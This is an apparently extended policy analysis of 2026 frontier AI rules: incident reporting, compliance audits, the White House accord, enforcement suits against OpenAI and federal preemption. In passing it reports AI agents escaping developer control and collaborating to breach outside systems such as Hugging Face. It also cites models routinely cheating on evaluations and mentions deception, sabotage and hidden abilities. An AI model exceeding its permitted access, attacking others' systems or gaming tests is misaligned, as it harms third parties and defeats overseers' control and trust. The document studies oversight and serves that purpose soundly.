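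OpenAI's public statement of 21 July met all of these deadlines except possibly the 24-hour one, depending on the hour. In August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had collaborated through message boards without human involvement, as Fortune (2026) reported. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 were in the attack. But a "short and plain statement" filed by 4 August could have omitted all of these details.

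Counting from 20 July also gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs before the attack that its agents had escaped. If staff had learned enough to suspect a reportable incident, New York's 72 hours would have started then. The period would not have begun if nobody noticed, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one. The EU Code partly addresses this by having signatories look for incidents in media reports, social media posts and other outside sources. A signatory doing so would have come across Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

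### The Medicare portal and the incidents nobody reported

OpenAI was slower in a second case. In August 2026, it learned of an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and it reported the incident to the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. It would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline. It would also have missed California's 15-day deadline if it had learned of the incident before 26 August.

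Those deadlines would apply only if the incident met the definitions, which under the state laws require an injury, a catastrophe or certain kinds of deception. Even then, the ordinary report under the state laws goes to a state agency, and the report under the EU Code goes to European authorities. Neither the state laws nor the Code has a general rule requiring a developer to tell the organisation its model has attacked, or that organisation's government if it is outside the EU.

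One plausible reason for the difference in speed is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach, so OpenAI could not have kept the event secret. Two cases are too few to prove this explanation, but they show how much disclosure times vary when companies set their own.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites alleged incidents involving Australian government websites, the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. It also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. Bonta also said that OpenAI had failed to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

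These claims are unproven, and the figure of 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. But outsiders cannot tell whether developers that disclosed nothing had no incidents or kept them private.

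Published accounts of the suit describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, but no claim over a failure to file an incident report. This is consistent with the state's earlier view that SB 53 did not require one.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when nobody is harmed. They would also include events that reveal failures in a company's security or unexpected model abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattack. A regulator would need the power to adjust the list as it learned which events mattered and to investigate when a first report left out something important.

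The main objection to a wider reporting duty is that it would produce too many reports. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, so a rule covering every deceptive act could overwhelm an agency with trivial cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice in urgent cases and give details once they have contained the problem. Companies would combine less serious events in periodic reports.

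A simpler test would be whether a model had entered an outside computer system without permission. Staff could usually answer that within hours, without deciding what counts as deception or estimating a change in catastrophic risk. The test would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Even if all of the 80 or so incidents in California's complaint had required a one-page notice, a company of OpenAI's size could have written them easily. The test would miss a model that deceived its developer without leaving the company's network, so it would have to supplement the deception clause.

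California would have to change its definition of an incident by statute, and the yearly review of SB 53's definitions does not cover it. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail or more kinds of report, but it is less clear that the regulator could override the four clauses in the act.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but thought there was more to do. In late August, OpenAI asked California for a tougher law. On 4 September, Wiener and two other legislators, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Companies could agree on a pact faster than three legislatures could amend their laws, and six of them signed the White House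 accord by the end of the month.

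## Having compliance audited

Each of the six signatories to the White House accord promises to have an outsider check its safety controls. Illinois law will require an outside check from 2028, and the EU Code already calls for outside testing of models. People call all of these audits, but they assess different things.

### Following the rules and being safe

A compliance audit determines, mostly from records and interviews, whether a company did what its own framework or the law required. It differs from a safety evaluation, which measures how dangerous a model is with its safeguards in place, mostly by testing the model itself.

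Suppose Larkfield's framework gives outside specialists 40 hours to get around a model's safeguards before release. An auditor reads the logs and confirms that they worked the full 40 hours on the right version and failed. The auditor also confirms that outside experts graded the biology trial and that the right executive approved the release, so Larkfield passes the audit. An evaluator then works on the same model for 200 hours and finds a series of innocent-looking questions that gets the model to plan the production of a dangerous virus. The model was unsafe to release even though Larkfield had followed every rule in its framework.

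This would not take unusual bad luck. If a team needs 100 hours on average to find such a weakness, and is equally likely to find it in any hour, the chance of missing it is:

after 40 hours: e^(−40/100) ≈ 67%

after 200 hours: e^(−200/100) ≈ 14%

Larkfield's test would miss the weakness two times in three, but the auditor would record the test as complete every time. The mistake was choosing 40 hours, and a compliance audit does not assess that choice.

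Larkfield could also fail an audit when nobody was in danger, for example if 31 employees could read the weights of a harmless model when the framework allowed only 25.

An audit can still settle questions that testing a model cannot. When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its policy required the company to halt further development, but outsiders could not tell whether it had. An auditor with the training logs could have found out in a few days, while government evaluators such as AISI could not have done so from the model alone.

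Some audits fall between the two kinds and test whether a company's controls work. Larkfield states in its framework that any attempt to copy weights to an unregistered device triggers an alert. A compliance auditor might check only that the alert system exists, while an auditor of controls could try to copy dummy files to such a device 50 times and count the alerts. If 46 attempts triggered one, the system worked in 92% of the tests, and someone would then have to decide whether that is good enough.

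### What the White House accord promises

The accord is a single page of text, with signatures on another. Its premise is that every company that develops and deploys frontier models should have "robust internal processes and controls", in the words quoted by National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It then sets out four commitments:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the company intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
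2. **An empowered internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses the same controls.
4. **An independent board committee.** A committee of directors oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

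The arrangement resembles the one banks use for financial risk, in which one group runs a control, another checks it, and directors oversee both. The reason, according to National Law Review, is that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. Separation helps only if the people who check have some protection from the people they check. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so the directors on its committee would depend on him for their seats.

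The third commitment is the least specific. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it specifies no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

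On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed the first dates. CNA quotes the White House statement at some length:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor alignment in critical areas, so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways" |
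| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The companies committed to the minimum standards, but the board meeting is only an aim, so a company whose committee first met in March could say that it had tried. For controls, companies only have to announce a process by the December date, so a company could meet it without having changed any control.

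Each company hires its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so in January the auditor may have little to audit against. It could spend the month advising the company on the standards, but it would then be judging its own advice, which auditors in other fields usually avoid. The milestones also don't set a date for finishing an audit or require that it be published.

Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), reported that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, since anyone can now ask six named companies on 1 January whether they have an auditor and who it is, a question that would have been no use in October. How much the answer means will depend on the contract between the company and the auditor, which nobody has promised to publish.

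A government report on AI may also follow soon after the deadlines. President Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials on 4 October, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' minimum standards are due.

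### Illinois makes the audit a duty

SB 315 is the first of the three state laws to require an audit, which large frontier developers will need every year from 2028. According to the National Law Review, the auditor must be an independent third party with demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the act.

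Because the act requires a developer to follow its own framework, the audit covers the company's promises as well as the state's rules. The word "substantially" gives the auditor some discretion. Six extra people on Larkfield's access list for one busy week might not change the auditor's conclusion, but six extra people all year probably should. Larkfield would pass in the 40-hour example because the act lets the company decide how long its specialists work.

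Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. This deadline prevents a company from withholding an unfavorable report for months, but the company can still argue over drafts before the auditor delivers the final version.

Illinois's framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have no past year of compliance to examine. If the first audit covers all of 2028, the public will see the result in early 2029, more than two years after the accord's auditors are due to start work. During that period, the accord adds to the law, at least for the companies that signed it.

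### California's two bills on auditors

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties but does not require an audit. Two other California bills cover the people who check compliance.

SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private certification. The attorney general would designate private bodies with their own safety standards, and a developer could choose to submit a model to one of them. If the body certified the model and the developer was later sued over an injury or property damage, the certificate would help its defence. This would give developers a reason to volunteer, which the accord does not. Certifiers might also compete to be lenient, because developers would want the protection from whichever body demanded least. The main check on that is the attorney general's power to withdraw a designation.

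AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would set up a public register of AI auditors. People who carry out AI audits required by state law would have to enrol, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. The register would let clients and regulators see who is in the market, but it would not test auditors' competence. The bill would affect frontier developers only if another state law required them to have an audit, which SB 53 does not.

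### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit reviews decisions the company has already made. If a developer releases a model every two months, the auditor's report may arrive after five of that year's six models are in public use. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, can examine a model while it is still under development.

Dario Amodei pledged in an essay of 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give outsiders similar access. Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic was also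 talking to METR, the nonprofit that reviewed its August risk report, about a role that METR would fund itself.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum was that an evaluator:

- is not owned or governed by a frontier AI company;
- has no other significant commercial business with one;
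- accepts no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture meets the first condition. It has trouble meeting the second, because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business customers. On the third, nothing suggests that Anthropic's payments depend on particular findings. But a contract of this size can still influence an evaluator, because the evaluator will want to renew it. Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. It said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

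METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which would put it ahead of Accenture on the second and third conditions. Critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A rule about money would not settle that complaint, and a rule against personal ties would be hard to write because most experts in the field know one another. It is probably better to use two evaluators with different weaknesses, one commercial and one with ties to the field, than to wait for an evaluator with no weaknesses. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a related point when he welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

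People embedded in a company who work alongside its engineers for two years may come to see the company's problems as the engineers do. Rotating them would help, though each new team would need months to learn the company's systems.

### Who chooses and pays

| Scheme | What the outsider checks | Who chooses the outsider | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | Not specified, so in practice the company | The board committee |
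| SB 315 | Substantial compliance with the act, and internal controls | The company, subject to rules on expertise and conflicts | The attorney general |
| SB 813, as first proposed | Whether a model meets a private body's standards | The company, from bodies the attorney general has designated | The private body, by withholding or withdrawing the certificate |
| EU Code | How dangerous the model is | The company, through a search for qualified evaluators | The AI Office |
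| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The models, including attempts to make them misbehave | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Every scheme gives the developer at least some choice of auditor. The Cato Institute considers this one of the accord's strengths. It argues that rules written in advance tend to be too prescriptive and harm innovation, and that letting laboratories choose an auditor without a government licence avoids part of the problem. The audit can still find a flawed process before anyone is hurt. If something does go wrong, a record of past audits would help a court distinguish recklessness from an unforeseeable accident.

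There are also practical reasons for flexibility. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A government that licensed auditors in 2026 would have had to define competence by that year's methods, and might have kept out a new firm with better ones. Licensing also takes time, and the accord's signatories have only weeks to hire an auditor.

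The objection is that an auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to please it. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A firm that audits thousands of shops would lose little income if one left, but a firm that specialises in frontier models and has two clients would lose half. Even without threatening to leave, a developer can choose a firm known for asking fewer questions.

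People in the auditing business make the same complaint. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary for Federal News Network, argues that a credible market needs rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the question of who audits the auditors. Both writers work for firms that sell assurance and would gain from rules that favoured established auditors. Still, their support for regulating their own trade is notable, and the incentive they describe does not depend on their motives.

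The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). The factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Repeat checks would work less well on AI companies, because the quality of a safety framework is much harder to measure than pollution. But vaguer standards also give a friendly auditor more room to be generous, so lenient auditing is likely to be at least as bad a problem.

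A government can preserve much of the flexibility that Cato values, by leaving methods open and requiring no licence, while still stopping a company from picking, paying and dismissing its own auditor. For instance, developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors for fixed three-year terms. A company would have the right to object to an auditor that also worked for a rival. This would take longer to set up than the accord, which is a fair reason to start with self-chosen auditors but not to keep them indefinitely.

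At a panel on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia said that his colleagues were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). They also want to avoid expanding government, which makes it harder to win support for a public body that would assign auditors. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. He has a point, because even a fully independent auditor can only offer an opinion if there is no agreed standard.

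### What the auditor may see

Access largely determines what an audit can find. An auditor who sees only Larkfield's documents can tell that the company has a rule limiting access to its weights. An auditor who also sees the access logs can count 31 names instead of 25. The auditor has to test the live system to discover that the alarm misses one copying attempt in twelve.

The accord sets no minimum for any of this. The EU Code requires that evaluators get adequate access and time, and it adds protections for outsiders who study a model after release. A signatory may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them for testing and publishing within the agreed terms. These protections matter because an evaluator that fears losing access or being sued has a reason to keep quiet, apart from its fee.

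Companies also have good reasons to limit access. Each outsider who can reach the weights is another person a foreign intelligence service could bribe or deceive, and an auditor with several clients could carry one company's secrets to another. Larkfield could reduce these risks by letting auditors work only on its own machines and giving them the logs but not the weights. It would be harder to justify withholding the results of failed tests, because auditors need those most and they reveal little to a thief.

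### Publishing the result and acting on it

Illinois publishes a summary and a redacted report, while the accord requires only that the board committee receive a report. Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly, and a detailed account of a weak control could help an attacker. But readers told only that a company "passed" can't tell how long the audit took or whether the auditor tested the controls or only read about them. A company could publish the auditor's name, the scope and length of the work, the standard applied and the number of unresolved problems without helping attackers.

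Under the accord, the company decides how to respond to a bad finding. If Larkfield's auditor reported in May that the alarm was unreliable, the board committee should have it repaired. If the committee preferred to wait until after a launch in June, the auditor would have nobody else to tell under the accord. In Illinois the attorney general would eventually see the finding and could take the company to court, but an annual report might arrive long after the launch. Companies could close part of this gap by adding a clause to the audit contracts they sign this month that allows the auditor to inform the government when a serious problem remains open after, say, 30 days.

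A positive audit also raises a problem. Cato asks whether a company that receives one could expect the government not to pursue it, and the accord does not address this. The original SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection in court. That protection would be reasonable if the certifier had tested the model well, but not if certification rested on a compliance audit. Larkfield kept its promise to test its safeguards for 40 hours, so under such an audit it could have used the protection to defend releasing a model whose safeguards failed after 200 hours.

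## Enforcing the commitments

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, and state attorneys general enforce the laws of California, New York and Illinois. No authority has a specific power to enforce the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, though consumer protection law may cover some of the promises in them. In 2026 the authorities mostly gathered information. Several states also sued OpenAI, but by early December no authority had publicly fined a developer under a frontier safety rule.

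| Law | Who acts | Maximum fine | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | $1 million per violation | None announced |
| RAISE Act | New York attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from January 2027 |
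| SB 315 | Illinois attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Main duties from 2028 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | California attorney general, among others | $2,500 per violation | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Federal consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually none for a first deceptive statement | Inquiry and subpoenas |

New York's figures are those that Governor Hochul's office gave when she signed the act in December 2025.

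### The European Commission

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through the AI Office. It can begin with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and include a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can then evaluate the model and, ultimately, restrict or recall it.

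Suppose the Commission asks Larkfield how outsiders tested its safeguards. Larkfield replies that specialists spent 40 hours testing them, but its logs record only 25 hours. The Commission could fine Larkfield for the false answer even if 25 hours of testing would have satisfied the Act.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The fixed sum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, for which it is the larger amount, so a company with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to 5% of it. For the largest developers, a ban from the EU market would probably cost more than any fine.

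The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's account gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe and saw the process from their side, describes the AI Office as very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

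Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, it is not known how many companies had to answer questions about severe risks.

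On 11 September, after OpenAI's agent incidents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A month later, officials were still reviewing the August replies and had announced no breach or penalty. No fine has come to light since. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, but it does mean that the strongest power in any of these frameworks remains untested.

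### What a $1 million fine means to a large developer

SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. For a company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the European and Californian maximums compare as follows:

EU: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million, or about 11 days of turnover

California: $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of turnover

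To reach the European figure, California would have to prove 600 violations and win the maximum penalty for each. That may be more plausible than it sounds, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. When 31 of Larkfield's employees could read the model weights instead of 25, a prosecutor might count one violation, six, or one for each day, while Larkfield would certainly argue for one.

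Whether a fine deters a company also depends on what it gains from the breach. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by skipping a promised test and launching early. Even if it were certain to pay California's $1 million, it would come out $49 million ahead. A European fine of $600 million would outweigh the gain if the developer saw more than an 8% chance of paying it:

$50 million ÷ $600 million ≈ 8.3%

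The calculation leaves out the harm to a company's reputation. A developer could lose customers and investors if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. But that pressure works only if somebody establishes the breach, and nobody has yet done so under SB 53.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the model had reached the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have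 put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model, where it wrote that high cyber risk called for the extra safeguards only in certain circumstances.

California has announced no action over the allegation, so nobody has settled whose reading was right. The dispute exposes a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own words. If a court accepts whatever the company says it meant, the company can resolve an unclear promise in its own favour on the day of a release. Companies would have more reason to write clearly if courts went by what an ordinary reader would understand. SB 53 does not specify which approach courts should take.

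The same complaint would be harder to bring now because OpenAI published a separate compliance document in May. A prosecutor would first have to show that the promise appears in that document and not only in the voluntary policy.

Developers could also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech and forces it to disclose trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). SB 53 also requires developers to publish information, so a developer might make the same arguments against it. The trade secrets argument would be weaker, because SB 53 allows redactions.

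### California's suit against OpenAI

When California sued over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November, it used older, more general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of that month. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

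California's suit against OpenAI has two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems. It argues under public nuisance law that the possible harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

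The fines could be tiny. If the court counted each of the 80 or so reported losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement would make the total far larger, reaching $2.5 billion for a million customers. The court orders Bonta wants probably matter more than either figure. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53 would not give him these orders, because its main remedy is a fine.

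The general laws also avoid SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, which the state had said the breach did not meet. But they give the judge little guidance. No statute specifies how secure a test environment must be, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature chose a disclosure law and that a court should not add technical duties the legislature left out. Bonta's best answer is that any business must avoid foreseeable harm to strangers, even without a specific statute. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

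OpenAI says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The office says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. No court has ruled on the dispute.

California has another source of leverage over OpenAI. The company began as a charity and needed to satisfy Attorney General Bonta's office before it restructured in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) records concessions from OpenAI, including that it would prioritise safety. Developers that began as ordinary companies made no such agreement with the state.

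### A broken promise as deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Cato Institute notes that, on this theory, the FTC could punish the accord's signatories for breaking their public promises.

Suppose Larkfield tells customers on its website that outside specialists test every model before release, then sells one that nobody outside has tested. The FTC would have to show that Larkfield made the claim to consumers, that the claim was untrue and that it could influence a purchase. A hospital choosing between suppliers might well care about such testing, but someone who wants help with recipes probably would not, and the FTC would have trouble showing that the claim affected that person's choice.

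The White House accord is a harder case. The companies made their commitments at a government event rather than in an advertisement, and much of the language is too loose to prove false. A company that had no outside auditor on 1 January would have broken a promise, but the FTC would also need evidence that it had misled people, for instance by falsely claiming to have an auditor or by advertising the promise after deciding not to keep it.

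Even a successful case might not produce a fine at first. The FTC can generally seek civil penalties only when a company has violated a specific rule or an earlier order. A first deceptive statement usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry covers alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October, it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they cover security incidents,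 safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The demand for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies told customers with what happened.

The FTC is also in an awkward political position. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force on AI, whose members agreed the accord's dates with the companies. He may therefore know better than most what the companies promised, but he would be enforcing an agreement that the president presented as self-policing. Cato asks whether the FTC would wait for a court ruling or settlement before imposing sanctions, and worries that without clear limits the administration could punish companies it dislikes.

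State attorneys general are already testing the theory. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law and is trying to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana followed with separate suits on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, and mention its cybersecurity incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

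These states want orders that go well beyond child safety. The eight states want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models until it has outside oversight, Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports. No frontier safety law now in force in the United States allows a state to demand either. Judges may be reluctant to grant such orders in cases that are mostly about how a chatbot treats teenagers, because a remedy should fit the wrong the state has proved.

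Consumer law is a poor long-term basis for frontier safety, because a company can avoid liability for deception by promising less. It is more useful for catching false claims about existing safeguards, and no company can defend such claims as prudent.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The state laws may not last in their present form. Federal law can override state law (preemption), and since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. On 11 December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. His executive order also denied part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

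An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The task force has to persuade a court to overturn it, and otherwise only Congress can displace it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a draft they had published in June, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The July bill would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. In exchange, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier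 laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would create a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text, which will have to specify how to compare two laws. Suppose Congress adopted a 15-day deadline for incident reports but a broad definition of an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, but its definition would be narrower. A court could apply New York's deadline to the federal definition, keep New York's whole rule alongside the federal one, or decide that the federal rule protects people better overall and overrides New York's.

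Supporters of a single national standard argue that because a model is the same product in every state, its developer has to satisfy the strictest legislature wherever it trains the model, so voters in one state can set policy for the whole country. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, said in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the United States behind China. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

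The patchwork argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. Most of those 131 laws are unrelated to catastrophic risk, and a developer that can write one framework for all three main frontier laws does not yet face a different set of rules in each state. That could change if more states pass their own versions, and a federal floor would not prevent that.

The states' best argument is that they have acted and Congress has not. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". In a November 2025 letter, a coalition of 36 attorneys general argued that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new ones as risks emerge (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). This argument is persuasive against a moratorium that puts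 nothing in place of state law. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would introduce audits nationwide and, in its June form, much larger fines than California's. But if that bill passes, Congress may leave its rules unchanged for years while states have no power to improve on them. A federal floor that states could exceed would remove that danger but sacrifice some uniformity, which seems a reasonable trade while the rules are still new.

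### Who could stop a model

Three federal proposals would go further than fines and let the government halt a frontier model.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Who could order a halt | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Those that train models above 10^26 FLOP | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Those whose system cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | Certain serious incidents |
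| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

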